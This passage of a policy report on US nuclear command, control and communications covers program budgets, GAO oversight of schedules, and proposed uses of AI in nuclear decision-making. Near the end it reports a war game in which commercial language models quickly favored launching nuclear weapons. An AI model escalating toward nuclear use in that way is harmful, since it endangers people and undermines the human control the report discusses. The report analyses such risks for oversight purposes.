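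An allowance based on a historical average offers little protection if one program goes far over budget. The Department of Defense's 2024 estimate for Sentinel was 81 percent above the program's 2020 baseline. The same percentage overrun on the E-130J relay aircraft, which the Navy expects to cost about $22.7 billion, would use up the whole $18 billion.

### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

Each year the administration requests money, and Congress authorizes programs in one law and funds them in another. These yearly appropriations are "discretionary" funding. In 2025 and 2026 the administration also counted on "mandatory" funding from reconciliation bills, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority.

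The table lists the main NC3 programs, with amounts in billions of dollars. The 2026 requests come from the Congressional Research Service, and the other columns come from the Department of Defense's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The amounts cover development and procurement.

| Program | 2025 actual | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-4C command post | 1.56 | 1.8 | 1.87 | 2.22 |
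| ESS satellites | 0.88 | 1.3 | 1.11 | 1.98 |
| E-130J relay aircraft | 0.73 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 1.66 |
| Next-Gen OPIR | 1.92 | 3.5, with the row below | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| Low- and medium-orbit warning satellites | 2.45 | See the row above | 2.37 | 4.98 |
| Total | 7.54 | 7.8 | 7.79 | 12.30 |

For 2026, Congress provided almost exactly the total in the table, though it gave ESS and the E-130J less than the department requested. The 2027 request is 58 percent higher than the 2026 amount, and more than half the increase is for the low- and medium-orbit satellites.

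The 2026 figures leave out a large sum. The department had also assumed that the 2025 reconciliation law (the One Big Beautiful Bill Act) would provide $9.4 billion for missile warning and tracking. The department's table is supposed to include mandatory money such as this, but its two rows for warning satellites add up to only $3.8 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts the regular 2026 appropriation for these satellites at $3.9 billion, so little or none of the $9.4 billion can be in the table.

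The money is probably for Golden Dome. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025), the Department of Defense listed $24.9 billion for that program, which it said would help pay for large numbers of sensors in space. If all $9.4 billion counted as 2026 spending on NC3, that year's total would be about $17.2 billion, and the 2027 request would be a cut of nearly 30 percent. The actual change is hard to determine because the department can commit the reconciliation money at any time until September 2029.

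The reconciliation law explicitly set aside much less for NC3. In section 20008 of the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), Congress provided $168 million to speed up the E-4C and $65 million to speed up NC3 modernization, out of about $10.8 billion for the Department of Defense's nuclear forces. The department's plan for 2026 included $110 million for the E-4C but had no separate line for the $65 million.

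For 2027 the administration is counting on another $350 billion in mandatory defense money. Liang (2026) reports in the Arms Control Today article *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* that nuclear weapons would get only small additions from it. Most of the nuclear program should therefore be safe if Congress does not pass a second reconciliation bill. Satellite communications are more exposed, since the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows $3.05 billion in mandatory money for them on top of $5.59 billion in discretionary money, although these amounts also cover tactical satellites.

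Congress had not finished its 2027 defense bills by September 3, 2026. The administration had requested $6.85 billion for missile warning and tracking, a figure that covers slightly more than the one in the table. The House voted to authorize $7.27 billion, and the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed $7.35 billion. The House Appropriations Committee, which helps decide how much money a program gets, proposed $6.42 billion.

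The authorizers added money mainly to save the two polar Next-Gen OPIR satellites. The administration requested nothing for them in 2027, even though GAO reported in July that their launches were still scheduled for 2028 and 2030. Section 1606 of the House bill would require the Air Force to continue the program. The requirement alone would not pay for the satellites, so their future depends on the final appropriation.

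The 2027 request also suggests that CBO's next estimate will be higher. The $79 billion for modernization averages $7.9 billion a year, while the five programs in the table would receive $12.3 billion in 2027. Even if CBO counted only half of the money for the low- and medium-orbit satellites, the total would be $9.8 billion. Spending normally peaks during production, so one expensive year does not prove the estimate wrong. But the plans have also grown since March 2024. The Air Force, for example, has since started Looking Glass-Next, which has no public estimate of its full cost yet. Canceling the polar satellites would offset some of this growth.

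### Why published totals differ

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in April 2026 that the 2027 budget invested $71 billion in "our nuclear triad and [nuclear command, control and communications]", according to the department's news story *War Department's $1.5 Trillion Budget Proposal Includes Sizable Nuclear Triad Investment*. He did not say how much was for NC3. The overview book lists 12 weapon and command programs by name, which total about $46 billion. The other $25 billion or so presumably covers smaller programs and the cost of running existing forces, and the book does not divide it between weapons and the command system.

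An estimate of the total cost of NC3 depends on how it counts systems that serve both nuclear and other missions. The Department of Defense's table includes the entire low- and medium-orbit warning program as nuclear modernization, whereas CBO counts half the cost of the low-orbit satellites. Both choices are reasonable. The full amount is what Congress must spend to have the satellites at all, and the half share is a rough guess at what the nuclear mission adds to the cost. But a total that mixes the two kinds of figures means very little.

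Sources also count different types of spending. CBO includes operating costs. The Congressional Research Service's budget reports track only development and procurement, and leave out crews, maintenance, construction and classified funding. They would not include a new hangar for the E-4C, for example.

Outsiders cannot fully estimate the cost because some of the spending is classified. In October 2025 the department reportedly gave Congress a classified, partial spending plan for about $90 billion of the $156.2 billion in defense money from the reconciliation law. Even members of Congress have had trouble tracking these funds. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that the 2026 budget seemed to have been written as if the reconciliation bill contained many items that were not in it.

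Some differences between sources have no obvious explanation. For example, Liang gives the 2027 request for the E-130J as $1.9 billion, compared with $1.66 billion in the department's table. Year-to-year comparisons are therefore safer within a single source.

### A budget category for NC3

Congress tried to make this spending easier to follow through section 1631 of the fiscal 2024 defense authorization act. The U.S. Code now requires the secretary of defense to place NC3 programs in a single "major force program", a category that groups budget lines by mission, regardless of service. This is meant to help the department set priorities among the programs. The services still request and spend the money.

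The secretary must also send Congress a report on the NC3 budget with each budget request from fiscal 2025 through fiscal 2030. The report must identify the funding as a line item and compare it with the previous budget, the department's multiyear plans and the amount Congress appropriated the year before. It must explain significant changes, priorities, challenges and risks. Members of Congress could then see whether a service had cut a terminal while the matching satellite went ahead.

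The law's definition of NC3 does not explicitly include early warning, so it is unclear whether warning satellites count. The definition covers programs that let the president exercise authority over nuclear weapons and let commanders direct them, including those that help senior leaders decide whether to use the weapons. Warning satellites would seem to qualify, since a president needs to know about an attack before responding to it. A narrow reading that excluded early warning would reduce CBO's estimate from $154 billion to $76 billion.

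The report must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The law does not require the department to publish it, and the overview book for 2027 has no NC3 total. The reporting requirement ends with the 2030 budget, years before the last of the new equipment is due.

Congress may also less often receive another report, which covers plans for nuclear weapons, delivery systems and the command system. In a draft of the fiscal 2027 authorization bill, a House Armed Services Committee panel proposed that the report come only once every four years. Cost estimates can change greatly in that time, as when the Air Force's estimate for Sentinel rose by $63 billion in the four years after 2020.

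## Checking whether the programs are on time

The services that buy nuclear command equipment also set its schedules and report on its progress. The main outside check is GAO, whose auditors can read program documents, including classified ones, and question the officials in charge. GAO cannot order a program to change, but it reports its findings to Congress, which can withhold money or demand a plan.

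### How GAO checks a program

Congress requires GAO to assess the department's weapon programs every year through 2029. The July 2026 assessment covers 104 programs, which together are expected to cost more than $2.4 trillion. GAO collected cost and schedule reports, sent questionnaires to 72 programs, interviewed officials and compared their answers with documents such as risk assessments and cost estimates. Each program office then reviewed a draft, and GAO printed a summary of the office's reply.

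The auditors rate a technology's maturity on a nine-level scale. They want every critical technology to reach level 7, at which a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, before a program starts developing the product. For satellites they accept level 6, because realistic tests in space are difficult. They also check whether engineers have tested a prototype with all its parts together before settling the design, and whether the program runs security tests during development. The program to put new engines on the B-52, for example, plans two important cybersecurity tests after production starts, when faults are harder to fix.

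GAO judges a program's schedule by comparing this year's dates with last year's. In 2026, only two of the programs it examined closely had officially delayed their initial operational capability by more than a year, down from six in 2025. Eight others had delayed the tests or production decisions that lead up to that date. A missed intermediate date is often the earliest public sign of a delay. For example, if a program needs two years between its production decision and first use, and managers postpone the decision by a year but keep the final date, they have one year to do two years of work.

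GAO's averages also understate how long programs take. The 43 large programs that had already delivered an initial capability took about 11 years on average, and 17 others are expected to take more than 12 on average. The second average leaves out six programs that have no new delivery date yet, mostly because long delays forced them to redo their plans.

GAO also scores programs on seven practices it found at leading companies, such as delivering a basic version early and improving it. As of January 2026, the E-130J relay aircraft had fully adopted one of the seven and Sentinel two. These scores are weaker evidence than the dates, because a partly finished launch system cannot take over from a working one. Sentinel's managers said they preferred a different approach because of the program's deterrence mission.

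### What the nuclear command reviews found

Congressional committees also ask GAO for special reviews of NC3, but most of the results are secret. Between 2013 and 2017, GAO produced one restricted report, two classified reports and several classified briefings. The public can read only their titles and some short summaries. The March 2014 summary, for instance, mentions a large plan to combine the communications of nuclear forces, senior leaders and the offices that keep the government running in a catastrophe, but gives no further details because they are classified.

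On June 15, 2015, GAO published the review that found the bomber terminals had been deferred. Its auditors interviewed officials at STRATCOM, Global Strike Command and several Pentagon offices. The seven programs they reviewed included terminals, receivers, software for planning nuclear strikes, and a voice conferencing system for the president and other national leaders. GAO found progress in all seven but wrote that "known capability gaps or deficiencies remain". It made no recommendations, and the Defense Department had no formal comments.

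The bomber terminals still have not fully arrived. The Air Force awarded the original terminal contract to Boeing in 2002, then reopened the competition and chose Raytheon in June 2014. Defense Daily reported in 2025 that B-52s "are to carry" the terminals, and that the budgets for fiscal 2025 and 2026 included money for the first spare parts. Funding for spares suggests that installation is getting closer, but does not show when it will happen.

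GAO's 2017 review covered eight programs, including second stages of the very low frequency receiver and the aircrew terminal, so at least some of the later stages had moved ahead since 2015. This review made no recommendations either.

In its reviews of the wider nuclear enterprise, GAO tracked the department's progress on its own lists of tasks. GAO found that by November 2018 the department had closed 151 of the 247 items from its 2014 reviews of the nuclear forces, including 74 since October 2017. The department had also acted on an earlier GAO recommendation by issuing guidance on how to record the risks of each change, including unintended consequences. In 2020, GAO still wanted more complete tracking, and the department agreed.

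The yearly assessments of 2025 and 2026 made recommendations about how the department buys weapons in general. In 2025, GAO recommended policies that would lead programs to plan for early, basic versions. The department has agreed with many such recommendations since 2022, but as of July 2026 it had not fully carried them out. GAO's one new recommendation that month was that programs meant to deliver quickly should start only with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately. The department agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

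A recommendation stays open until GAO confirms what the agency has done about it. The department accepted all six recommendations in GAO's September 2025 report on the change from Minuteman III to Sentinel, but GAO lists all six as open. The Air Force has begun some of the recommended work. It set up a working group in June 2025 to write the missing risk management plan, which it aims to finish in 2026, and it expects to complete a study of personnel needs in 2027.

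### Sentinel's cost breach

Problems with the Sentinel missile program also affect the command equipment it pays for. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel had breached the Nunn-McCurdy law, which is meant to identify large cost increases.

The law applies to a program's cost per unit. A rise of 15 percent over the current baseline is a "significant" breach, which the B-52's new radar reached in 2025. A rise of 25 percent is "critical", according to The Washington Times (2026). The department must then end the program unless it certifies that the program is essential and meets several other conditions. For Sentinel, the unit cost is the cost of the whole program divided by 659 missiles, or about $214 million each at the 2024 estimate of $141 billion. This figure includes silos and cables, so higher construction costs can cause a breach even if the missiles cost no more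 than planned.

The department certified Sentinel in July 2024 but withdrew its Milestone B, the approval for full development. The $141 billion cost assumes a modified program. Without the changes, it would have been close to $160 billion, according to Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050*. In *Delivering deterrence*, the U.S. Air Force promised a new Milestone B decision by the end of 2026 and an initial capability in the early 2030s. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced the decision. In September, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures were not ready. The infrastructure plan was also still changing in October, when the Air Force was considering buying land for 120 new silos, according to Hadley's (2026) *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New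 Sentinel ICBM Silos*.

Sentinel's first flight shows why the definition of a milestone matters. In June 2025 GAO gave the date as March 2028, more than four years late. An Air Force official told Breaking Defense only that new dates would follow the restructuring. In February, GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) repeated the 2028 date. General Dale White, who supervises the program, responded that GAO's work "does not reflect where we are today", according to Defense One (2026).

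White had a point, since GAO's information was several months old. Stassis (2026) reported in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* that the Air Force now plans to begin flights in 2027 and by September had stacked an inert missile upright in preparation. But the first five flights will start from a pad above ground. The March 2028 flight was supposed to start from a silo, and GAO's July assessment puts the first silo launch between April and June 2030, a delay of about two years. Flying from a pad is still a sensible way to find faults in the missile early, but it provides less evidence about the silos and launch equipment that would carry out a president's order.

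### Why programs run late

GAO blames much of the delay on immature technology. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the department's five-year fast track before their technologies were mature. Sentinel is not on the fast track, and only four of its 15 critical technologies are mature. GAO contrasts the fast-track programs with the F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technologies and reached full production within five years. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the F-15EX is a new version of an existing aircraft and would probably have been quicker anyway.

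Other nuclear programs show that mature technology is not enough to keep a program on time. The geosynchronous warning satellites were late even though their critical technologies were mature. The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile started with immature technologies, yet in 2026 the program reported only a four-month delay to its initial capability.

Software is a more consistent problem. Sentinel's programmers have written about 18 percent of the planned code, and the total has barely changed since late 2024 because the team went back to work on requirements. That may save them from writing the wrong code. More of the code than expected will need nuclear certification, an extra review for software used with nuclear weapons.

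In April 2026 the Space Force canceled a new ground control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. The Space Force had formally accepted the software in July 2025, but testers then found extensive problems when they connected it to the rest of the GPS system. Ground software for warning satellites faces the same kind of test because it also has to work with several generations of equipment.

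Suppliers have also caused delays, such as by delivering the circuit boards and laser terminals for the smaller warning satellites late. Staffing difficulties may make such problems harder to manage. Most of the 48 programs that GAO questioned about their practices reported difficulties with their acquisition workforce, and most were not filling vacant posts.

Requirements cause trouble when they are too ambitious, incomplete or out of date. Managers of the B-52's new radar dropped five of 25 planned capabilities to control cost and delay, after already spending time and money on them. The requirements for the polar warning satellites predate the department's zero trust standard for cybersecurity, and the program does not plan to adopt the standard in full. The program office says strict access controls and continuous monitoring will protect the system similarly.

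Finally, programs can be delayed by equipment from outside the program. A finished warning satellite has had to wait for a rocket, and the equipment for launching missiles from aircraft has to wait for Sentinel. The cruise missile was delayed largely because the older aircraft used to test it were in poor condition. Delays caused by old equipment are likely to become more common the longer the old fleet has to serve.

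### How much delay can each schedule absorb?

How much a delay matters depends on the margin, which is the time between the date a replacement is ready and the date the old system can no longer serve. A two-year delay may be harmless if the old system can last another ten years, but even six months may be serious if it can't. "Ready" should mean that enough of the new equipment is in service to do the job, which usually happens well after the first delivery.

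The margin also has to cover future delays. Dividing it by the number of years until the old system's end date gives the average amount the successor's date can slip each year without leaving a gap. For example, if the old system has ten years left and the margin is 20 months, the successor's date can slip by two months every year and the successor will still arrive just as the old system stops.

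The table applies this method to the dates in earlier sections, counting from December 2026.

| Old system and successor | End date of the old system | Date of the successor | Margin | Slip it can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-4B to E-4C command post | June 2037, when a support contract ends | July 2036 | 11 months | 1 month a year |
| E-6B to E-130J submarine relay | End of fiscal 2038 | Testing starts in June 2033 or later | 5 years at most | 5 months a year |
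| E-6B to Looking Glass-Next | End of fiscal 2038 | Testing in mid-2037, if the Air Force signs a contract by the end of 2028 | 15 months at most | 1 month a year |
| Minuteman III to Sentinel | 2036 in earlier plans, possibly 2050 | Initial capability in the early 2030s, last field unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SBIRS to Next-Gen OPIR warning satellites | Unknown | First launch in October 2026 or later, polar capability in 2030 | Unknown | Unknown |
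| AEHF to ESS communications satellites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Older bomber links to FAB-T terminals | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SACCS message network to its replacement | Unknown | Fiscal 2020 in the original plan, now unclear | Unknown | Unknown |

The first geosynchronous warning satellite was ordered in 2018 for launch in 2023 and is apparently still on the ground. Its launch date has slipped by four to six months for every year that has passed. At that rate, the E-130J would lose most or all of its schedule margin, and the other two aircraft would arrive years after the dates in the table. One satellite's delays are not enough to predict how three aircraft programs will go, but the E-130J's production decision has already slipped by about a year.

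The aircraft margins also depend on what kind of end date the table uses. The Air Force could extend the E-4B's support contract, so June 2037 is not a firm limit. The two E-6B margins are measured only to the start of operational testing, so the actual margins are smaller.

Officials can also postpone an old system's retirement because its replacement is late. If the Air Force keeps Minuteman III until 2050 instead of 2036, the margin will grow by 14 years on paper, but the missiles will be no more durable. The later date is reassuring only if engineers have tested the old parts and found that they will last, and even then the engineers may be wrong. In its 2020 review, GAO reported that some submarine parts had failed even though designers had never expected anyone to replace them.

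### What outsiders cannot check

Five of the eight margins are unknown. Some of the missing dates may be in classified plans, while others may not exist because nobody has settled the schedule. Outsiders often cannot tell which. Even for the E-130J, GAO could not publish how far the classified initial capability date has moved.

GAO's yearly assessment leaves out classified programs and those with a large amount of sensitive information. It does not list the programs it leaves out, so a reader cannot tell whether the E-4C and ESS lack entries for that reason or another. FORGE, the ground system for warning satellites, no longer appears because the Space Force moved it to a separate process for buying software, which was outside the scope of GAO's review. A delay to FORGE could limit several types of satellite. GAO or Congress could still examine the program elsewhere.

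The department also did not issue its usual full set of acquisition reports for fiscal 2024. Officials said they had no multiyear spending plan to base new reports on. For some programs, GAO therefore had to use reports from December 2023.

Members of Congress and their staff can see more than the public can, including the classified versions of GAO's reviews. But GAO has recommended giving Congress more cost and schedule information on some NC3 systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department could help both Congress and the public, without revealing a weakness, by publishing whether the margin for each major system has grown or shrunk since the previous year.

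## Choosing where to use AI in the system

The new satellites, aircraft and cables could do their basic jobs without AI, but Admiral Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission. The command does not appear to have published a list of its AI tools, so outsiders have to rely on speeches and interviews to work out which uses are ideas and which are already in service.

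### Three kinds of software

People use "AI" for very different things, which makes official statements hard to compare. *PONI Live Debate* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the transcript of a January 2025 debate between two specialists. Sarah Mineiro, who with Hays wrote the Atlantic Council's study of nuclear command satellites, argued for relying more on AI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued against it. Mineiro used the definition in US law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. At least three kinds of software could fit that definition.

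Fixed-rule software follows instructions that programmers wrote. A rule might flag a bright point in an infrared image if it appears in five frames in a row and moves as fast as a rocket could. Such programs can still surprise their users, as happened in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. But Scharre pointed out that investigators can read the code afterwards and find out what went wrong.

To train a machine-learning program for a single task, engineers give it many labeled examples, such as satellite photographs with and without missile launchers. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule, so engineers often have trouble finding out why the program gave a particular answer.

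Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, and a single model can summarize reports, write code and draft plans. A model can also produce an explanation of its answer, but Scharre warned that the explanation may not give the real reason for the answer.

The distinction helps explain an apparent contradiction about whether AI is already in use. Mineiro said AI already analyzes data from missile warning sensors. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who once led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote for the Arms Control Association in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Mineiro's claim is easy to accept if AI includes fixed rules. Hays recounts that computers processed air defense radar data in the 1950s and that warning satellites recognized missile plumes automatically by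 the 1970s. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls the present warning technology "semi-automated".

It is less clear whether trained models are part of the warning system. In written testimony in March 2025, which Hays quotes, General Cotton still spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Correll's later statement does not necessarily mean the gap has closed, because STRATCOM's mission also includes intelligence, planning and ordinary staff work.

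### Ideas, tests and tools in service

In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) said STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". These tools gather or summarize information, or draft options, for a person who decides. In March 2025 a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers suggested several more uses, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Correll suggested others after taking command in December 2025, in a speech covered by GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

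| Use | Who proposed it | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor and intelligence data | Cotton in 2024, Correll as commander | Automated warning software in service for decades; experiments with newer AI; AI tools in service in conventional intelligence |
| Detecting network intrusions | Colonel Ryan Rose, March 2025 | An idea for NC3; related military research |
| Planning and decision support | Cotton in 2024, Correll as commander | Tools in development in October 2024; present status unclear |
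| Routing messages | Major General Ty Neuman, March 2025 | An idea |
| Maintenance and logistics | Rose, March 2025 | An idea for NC3; tools in service elsewhere in the military |

None of these officials named a contract, a budget line or a date for fielding a tool in those remarks. At STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in August 2026, Correll said the department was integrating AI as it modernized NC3, and argued that integration would matter more than innovation alone, according to Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*. The report of the speech gives no examples. The public record does not identify a funded program for any of the five uses in NC3, though some of the work may be funded under general headings such as data or cloud computing, or in classified accounts.

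Data may be a bigger obstacle than the AI. Cotton said incompatible formats and long waits for permission to operate new systems were holding STRATCOM back. He wanted staff to stop entering data by hand and the organizations that own data to treat it as a shared resource. Correll was still complaining that agencies and commands kept intelligence data to themselves, and said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use.

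### Sorting sensor and intelligence data

The argument for AI is most straightforward for sensor data, because sensors collect more than people can read. In November 2024 Cotton spoke of "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor", TWZ reported. He wanted AI to speed up work on intelligence products and checks on the status of US forces. Hays adds that AI could combine data from radars and satellites and help tell missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops US missile defenses, has experimented with using AI to pick out missile tracks in cluttered surroundings.

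Scharre objected that nobody has training data for a nuclear war, so a program could work well in peacetime and fail in a crisis. Mineiro agreed that the data are limited. Language models have become much better at unfamiliar problems since that debate, so Scharre's claim that AI is "terrible at adapting to novelty" is now too broad. But there are still no data from a nuclear war to check their answers against.

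The objection also applies to some tasks more than others. Warning satellites have observed many real space launches and missile tests, so engineers have examples of what a rocket looks like, but they have none of the start of a nuclear attack. A trained model is therefore easier to justify for detecting and tracking single missiles than for judging what a group of launches means.

Scharre similarly called it sensible to use computer vision to identify a mobile missile launcher and report its location, but said that having AI predict a surprise attack would be "a terrible application." Correll's proposal falls between these two uses. He said AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, which would give leaders more warning. An analyst can check photographs to confirm that 12 launchers have left their garages, but has no similar way to check an AI estimate of a 70 percent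 chance of attack.

Even accurate tracking carries strategic risks. Shanahan considers continuous tracking of other countries' nuclear forces especially destabilizing. If Russia or China believed that the United States could find all its mobile launchers and submarines, it might fear losing them in a first strike and feel pressure to use them early. The United States would have the same worry about its own submarines. Better tracking could also calm a crisis by showing that an enemy's forces had not moved, but the enemy would have little reason to find being tracked reassuring.

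### Detecting intrusions

Rose, a Space Force officer who helps run military communications programs at Space Systems Command, mentioned cybersecurity only briefly, saying that AI could find useful trends in the data. A common method is to train a program on normal network traffic and have it flag anything unusual. Machine learning suits this task because networks produce plenty of data every day.

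False alarms are the main difficulty. If a network makes a million connections a day and the program wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts receive 1,000 false alerts a day. A crisis would probably make this worse, because staff would send more messages, at odd hours and over backup routes, which would look unusual to a program trained on peacetime traffic.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the program can do in response. A false alarm wastes some time if the program can only alert an analyst, but it might block a real order if the program can disconnect a radio. According to Hays, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research, has been developing programs that defend networks on their own. These programs could respond much faster than people, but in nuclear command it would be safer to begin with alerts and let software disconnect equipment only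 where another communication route is sure to remain.

### Routing messages

Neuman, then director of plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, proposed that AI choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. He said that signals would be "going in 100 different directions" and that a human operator could not tell which paths an enemy had compromised.

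For a nuclear order, choosing a single path would be worse than the present system, which sends the order by several routes at once. Suppose three independent routes each work 70 percent of the time. At least one copy would get through about 97 percent of the time, which is better than a single well-chosen route that works 90 percent of the time. AI would be more useful for traffic that is too bulky to send several times, such as sensor data or a video conference. Hays suggests it could also detect jamming and restore broken links faster than people could.

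Rerouting software might accidentally cut an important official out of a conference, for example by dropping a slow link to the secretary of defense's aircraft to save capacity. Authority would then shift in practice to whoever was still connected. Hays rates this risk as medium. Engineers could reduce it with a fixed rule that the software may never drop certain people.

Neuman also wanted a person to make sure that the data being sent is "exactly right". Human review would protect the content of a message much better than its route, because a person can compare the message with the original but, by Neuman's own account, could not judge whether the software had chosen a safe path.

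### Planning and drafting options

Cotton wanted AI to speed up planning. If the president asked for something new, for example, STRATCOM might now need a couple of hours to work out how to do it, and Cotton wanted to return with options in a couple of minutes. He insisted that he was talking about planning rather than decisions, and that STRATCOM would never have anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

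The kind of software used to draft a strike option makes a large difference. Planners have to work out which weapons are available, whether they can reach the targets and when they would arrive. A fixed-rule program can check range and timing, and engineers can test it on thousands of invented cases with known answers. A language model could also suggest which targets would persuade an enemy to stop, but engineers have no known answers to test those suggestions against.

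Mineiro argued for AI but was wary of this second type of use. She supported AI for exercises, war games and peacetime planning, but said it becomes "less effective and less appropriate" as leaders get closer to choosing a response. Cotton's example comes quite close to that point, since the president would be waiting for the answer. Selecting the options matters even if a person makes the decision, because a president with ten minutes will probably consider only the three or four presented.

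Correll has since said that AI can provide war-gaming systems that quickly model missions. In a recent war game at King's College London, versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all quickly favored launching nuclear weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a republished Washington Post report. These were general commercial models, so the result does not show how a tool built for STRATCOM would behave. It is still a reason to compare a language model's moves with those of human experts whenever it plays the enemy in a planning exercise.

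Hays also sees a role for AI after an attack, when commanders would need to know which forces and communication links had survived. They would badly need the help, but it may be hardest to provide then, because many sensors would be gone and the data centers that run large models might be too. Cotton said STRATCOM was investing in secure cloud computing for its most important applications. Crews on the thin-line would need to be able to work without the cloud, so they would have to practice without the AI tools that run on it.

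### Maintenance and logistics

Rose proposed using AI to study past equipment data, predict failures and plan upgrades. Hays reasonably puts predictive maintenance in his lowest risk category. If the software wrongly predicts that a pump will fail, a technician inspects a healthy pump. If it misses a failure, the regular inspections may still catch it, as long as managers have not canceled them to save money.

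Predictive maintenance may help less here than in commercial aviation, however, because many nuclear command fleets are tiny. Four E-4Bs produce few examples of any particular failure. Engineers could add data from other Boeing 747s for engines and landing gear, but not for equipment that only the E-4B carries. Predictive maintenance should work better for common parts such as power supplies and cooling units.

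### Would the president get more time?

Mineiro mainly argued that AI could give the president more time to think. If computers classified the missiles and worked out their paths faster, people would have more of the time before impact.

In warning of a missile attack, AI can save time on processing data, comparing reports and preparing a briefing, but it cannot make a missile climb above the clouds or come over a radar's horizon any sooner. If software cut those three steps from four minutes to two, a president with 10 minutes to decide would have 12 instead. The extra two minutes could be enough for another call to a radar site.

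Scharre replied that a faster answer helps only if leaders trust it. An unexplained prediction from an algorithm might add to the confusion, and officials could spend the time gained arguing about whether to believe it. This is more of a problem for predictions than for routine processing, which warning officers already rely on.

Hays is more concerned that speed will become a goal in itself, and that commanders might act on the first assessment before a second type of sensor confirms it. He compares this danger to the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He recommends putting resilience ahead of speed. A system that can survive an attack lets a president wait, which could be far more valuable than an extra two minutes.

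These positions are compatible if procedures specify in advance how to use the saved time. The department could keep requiring two kinds of sensor and reserve any time saved for checking and deliberation. Without such a rule, an enemy's faster weapons or a commander's wish to offer more options could easily use up that time.

### Errors that look authoritative

People may also trust a machine more than they should. Scharre's example was the Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Its crews were formally in control but did not understand how the automation was behaving. Shanahan expects this "automation bias" to be worse in a crisis, when people are short of time and under stress.

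Scharre contrasted this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received an alert in 1983 that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov thought a real surprise attack would involve many more missiles, and he knew the warning satellites were new and might not work properly, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre argued that an AI would have done whatever its training led it to do, without understanding the context or the stakes.

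The story supports both sides. A person's doubts stopped the false alarm, but an automated system had produced it, and a better system might not have. Chris Andrews, a National Defense University fellow who questioned the debaters, said that people have a poor record with nuclear weapons too. Andrews suggested that an automatic reminder to check the weapons could have helped before the mistaken B-52 flight of 2007.

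Scharre agreed that simple checks like this could be useful. He objected mainly to software so complex that its operators cannot tell when it is wrong. The reminder would be a fixed rule that adds a reason to stop, whereas an AI that announces an attack gives people a reason to act, so its mistakes would be far more dangerous. On this reasoning, the department should be more willing to use AI to question an alarm than to raise one. The "always" requirement limits this use, because software that dismissed a real attack would also be disastrous.

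Errors may also be hard to trace. Mineiro said a human must remain accountable for the decision, but she answered no when the moderator asked whether investigators could always trace responsibility for AI-assisted information that went into it.

### AI tools outside the nuclear system

Shanahan mainly argues that limits on AI inside NC3 do not cover everything that shapes a nuclear decision. Intelligence software, conventional weapons and office tools all affect what leaders believe is happening. Cotton had raised the same issue in 2024, when he called for research on the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes".

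Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarize 200 reports about Chinese missile bases, and the summary leaves out the word "unconfirmed". Three other offices use the summary in their assessments, and a briefer tells the president that three assessments agree. If the assessments were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.1 percent. But if all three depend on the same summary, the chance is about 10 percent. Human analysts make such mistakes too, but many offices using the same model could all make the same one.

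Language models are already common in the military. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI models, has nearly two million users, according to GovCIO Media. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the military had used its Claude models to analyze intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, but its competitors were also making deals with the Pentagon, and at least one had agreed to supply classified systems.

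That order followed a dispute that press reports linked to a nuclear attack. A defense official said Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, had asked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile aimed at the United States. The official said Amodei replied that the military could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false". *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the company's position that every version of its proposed contract language allowed missile defense. The reports disagree about whether the exchange took place in December or January. The disputed exchange concerned shooting missiles down, and neither report describes a request to use Claude to order a nuclear strike.

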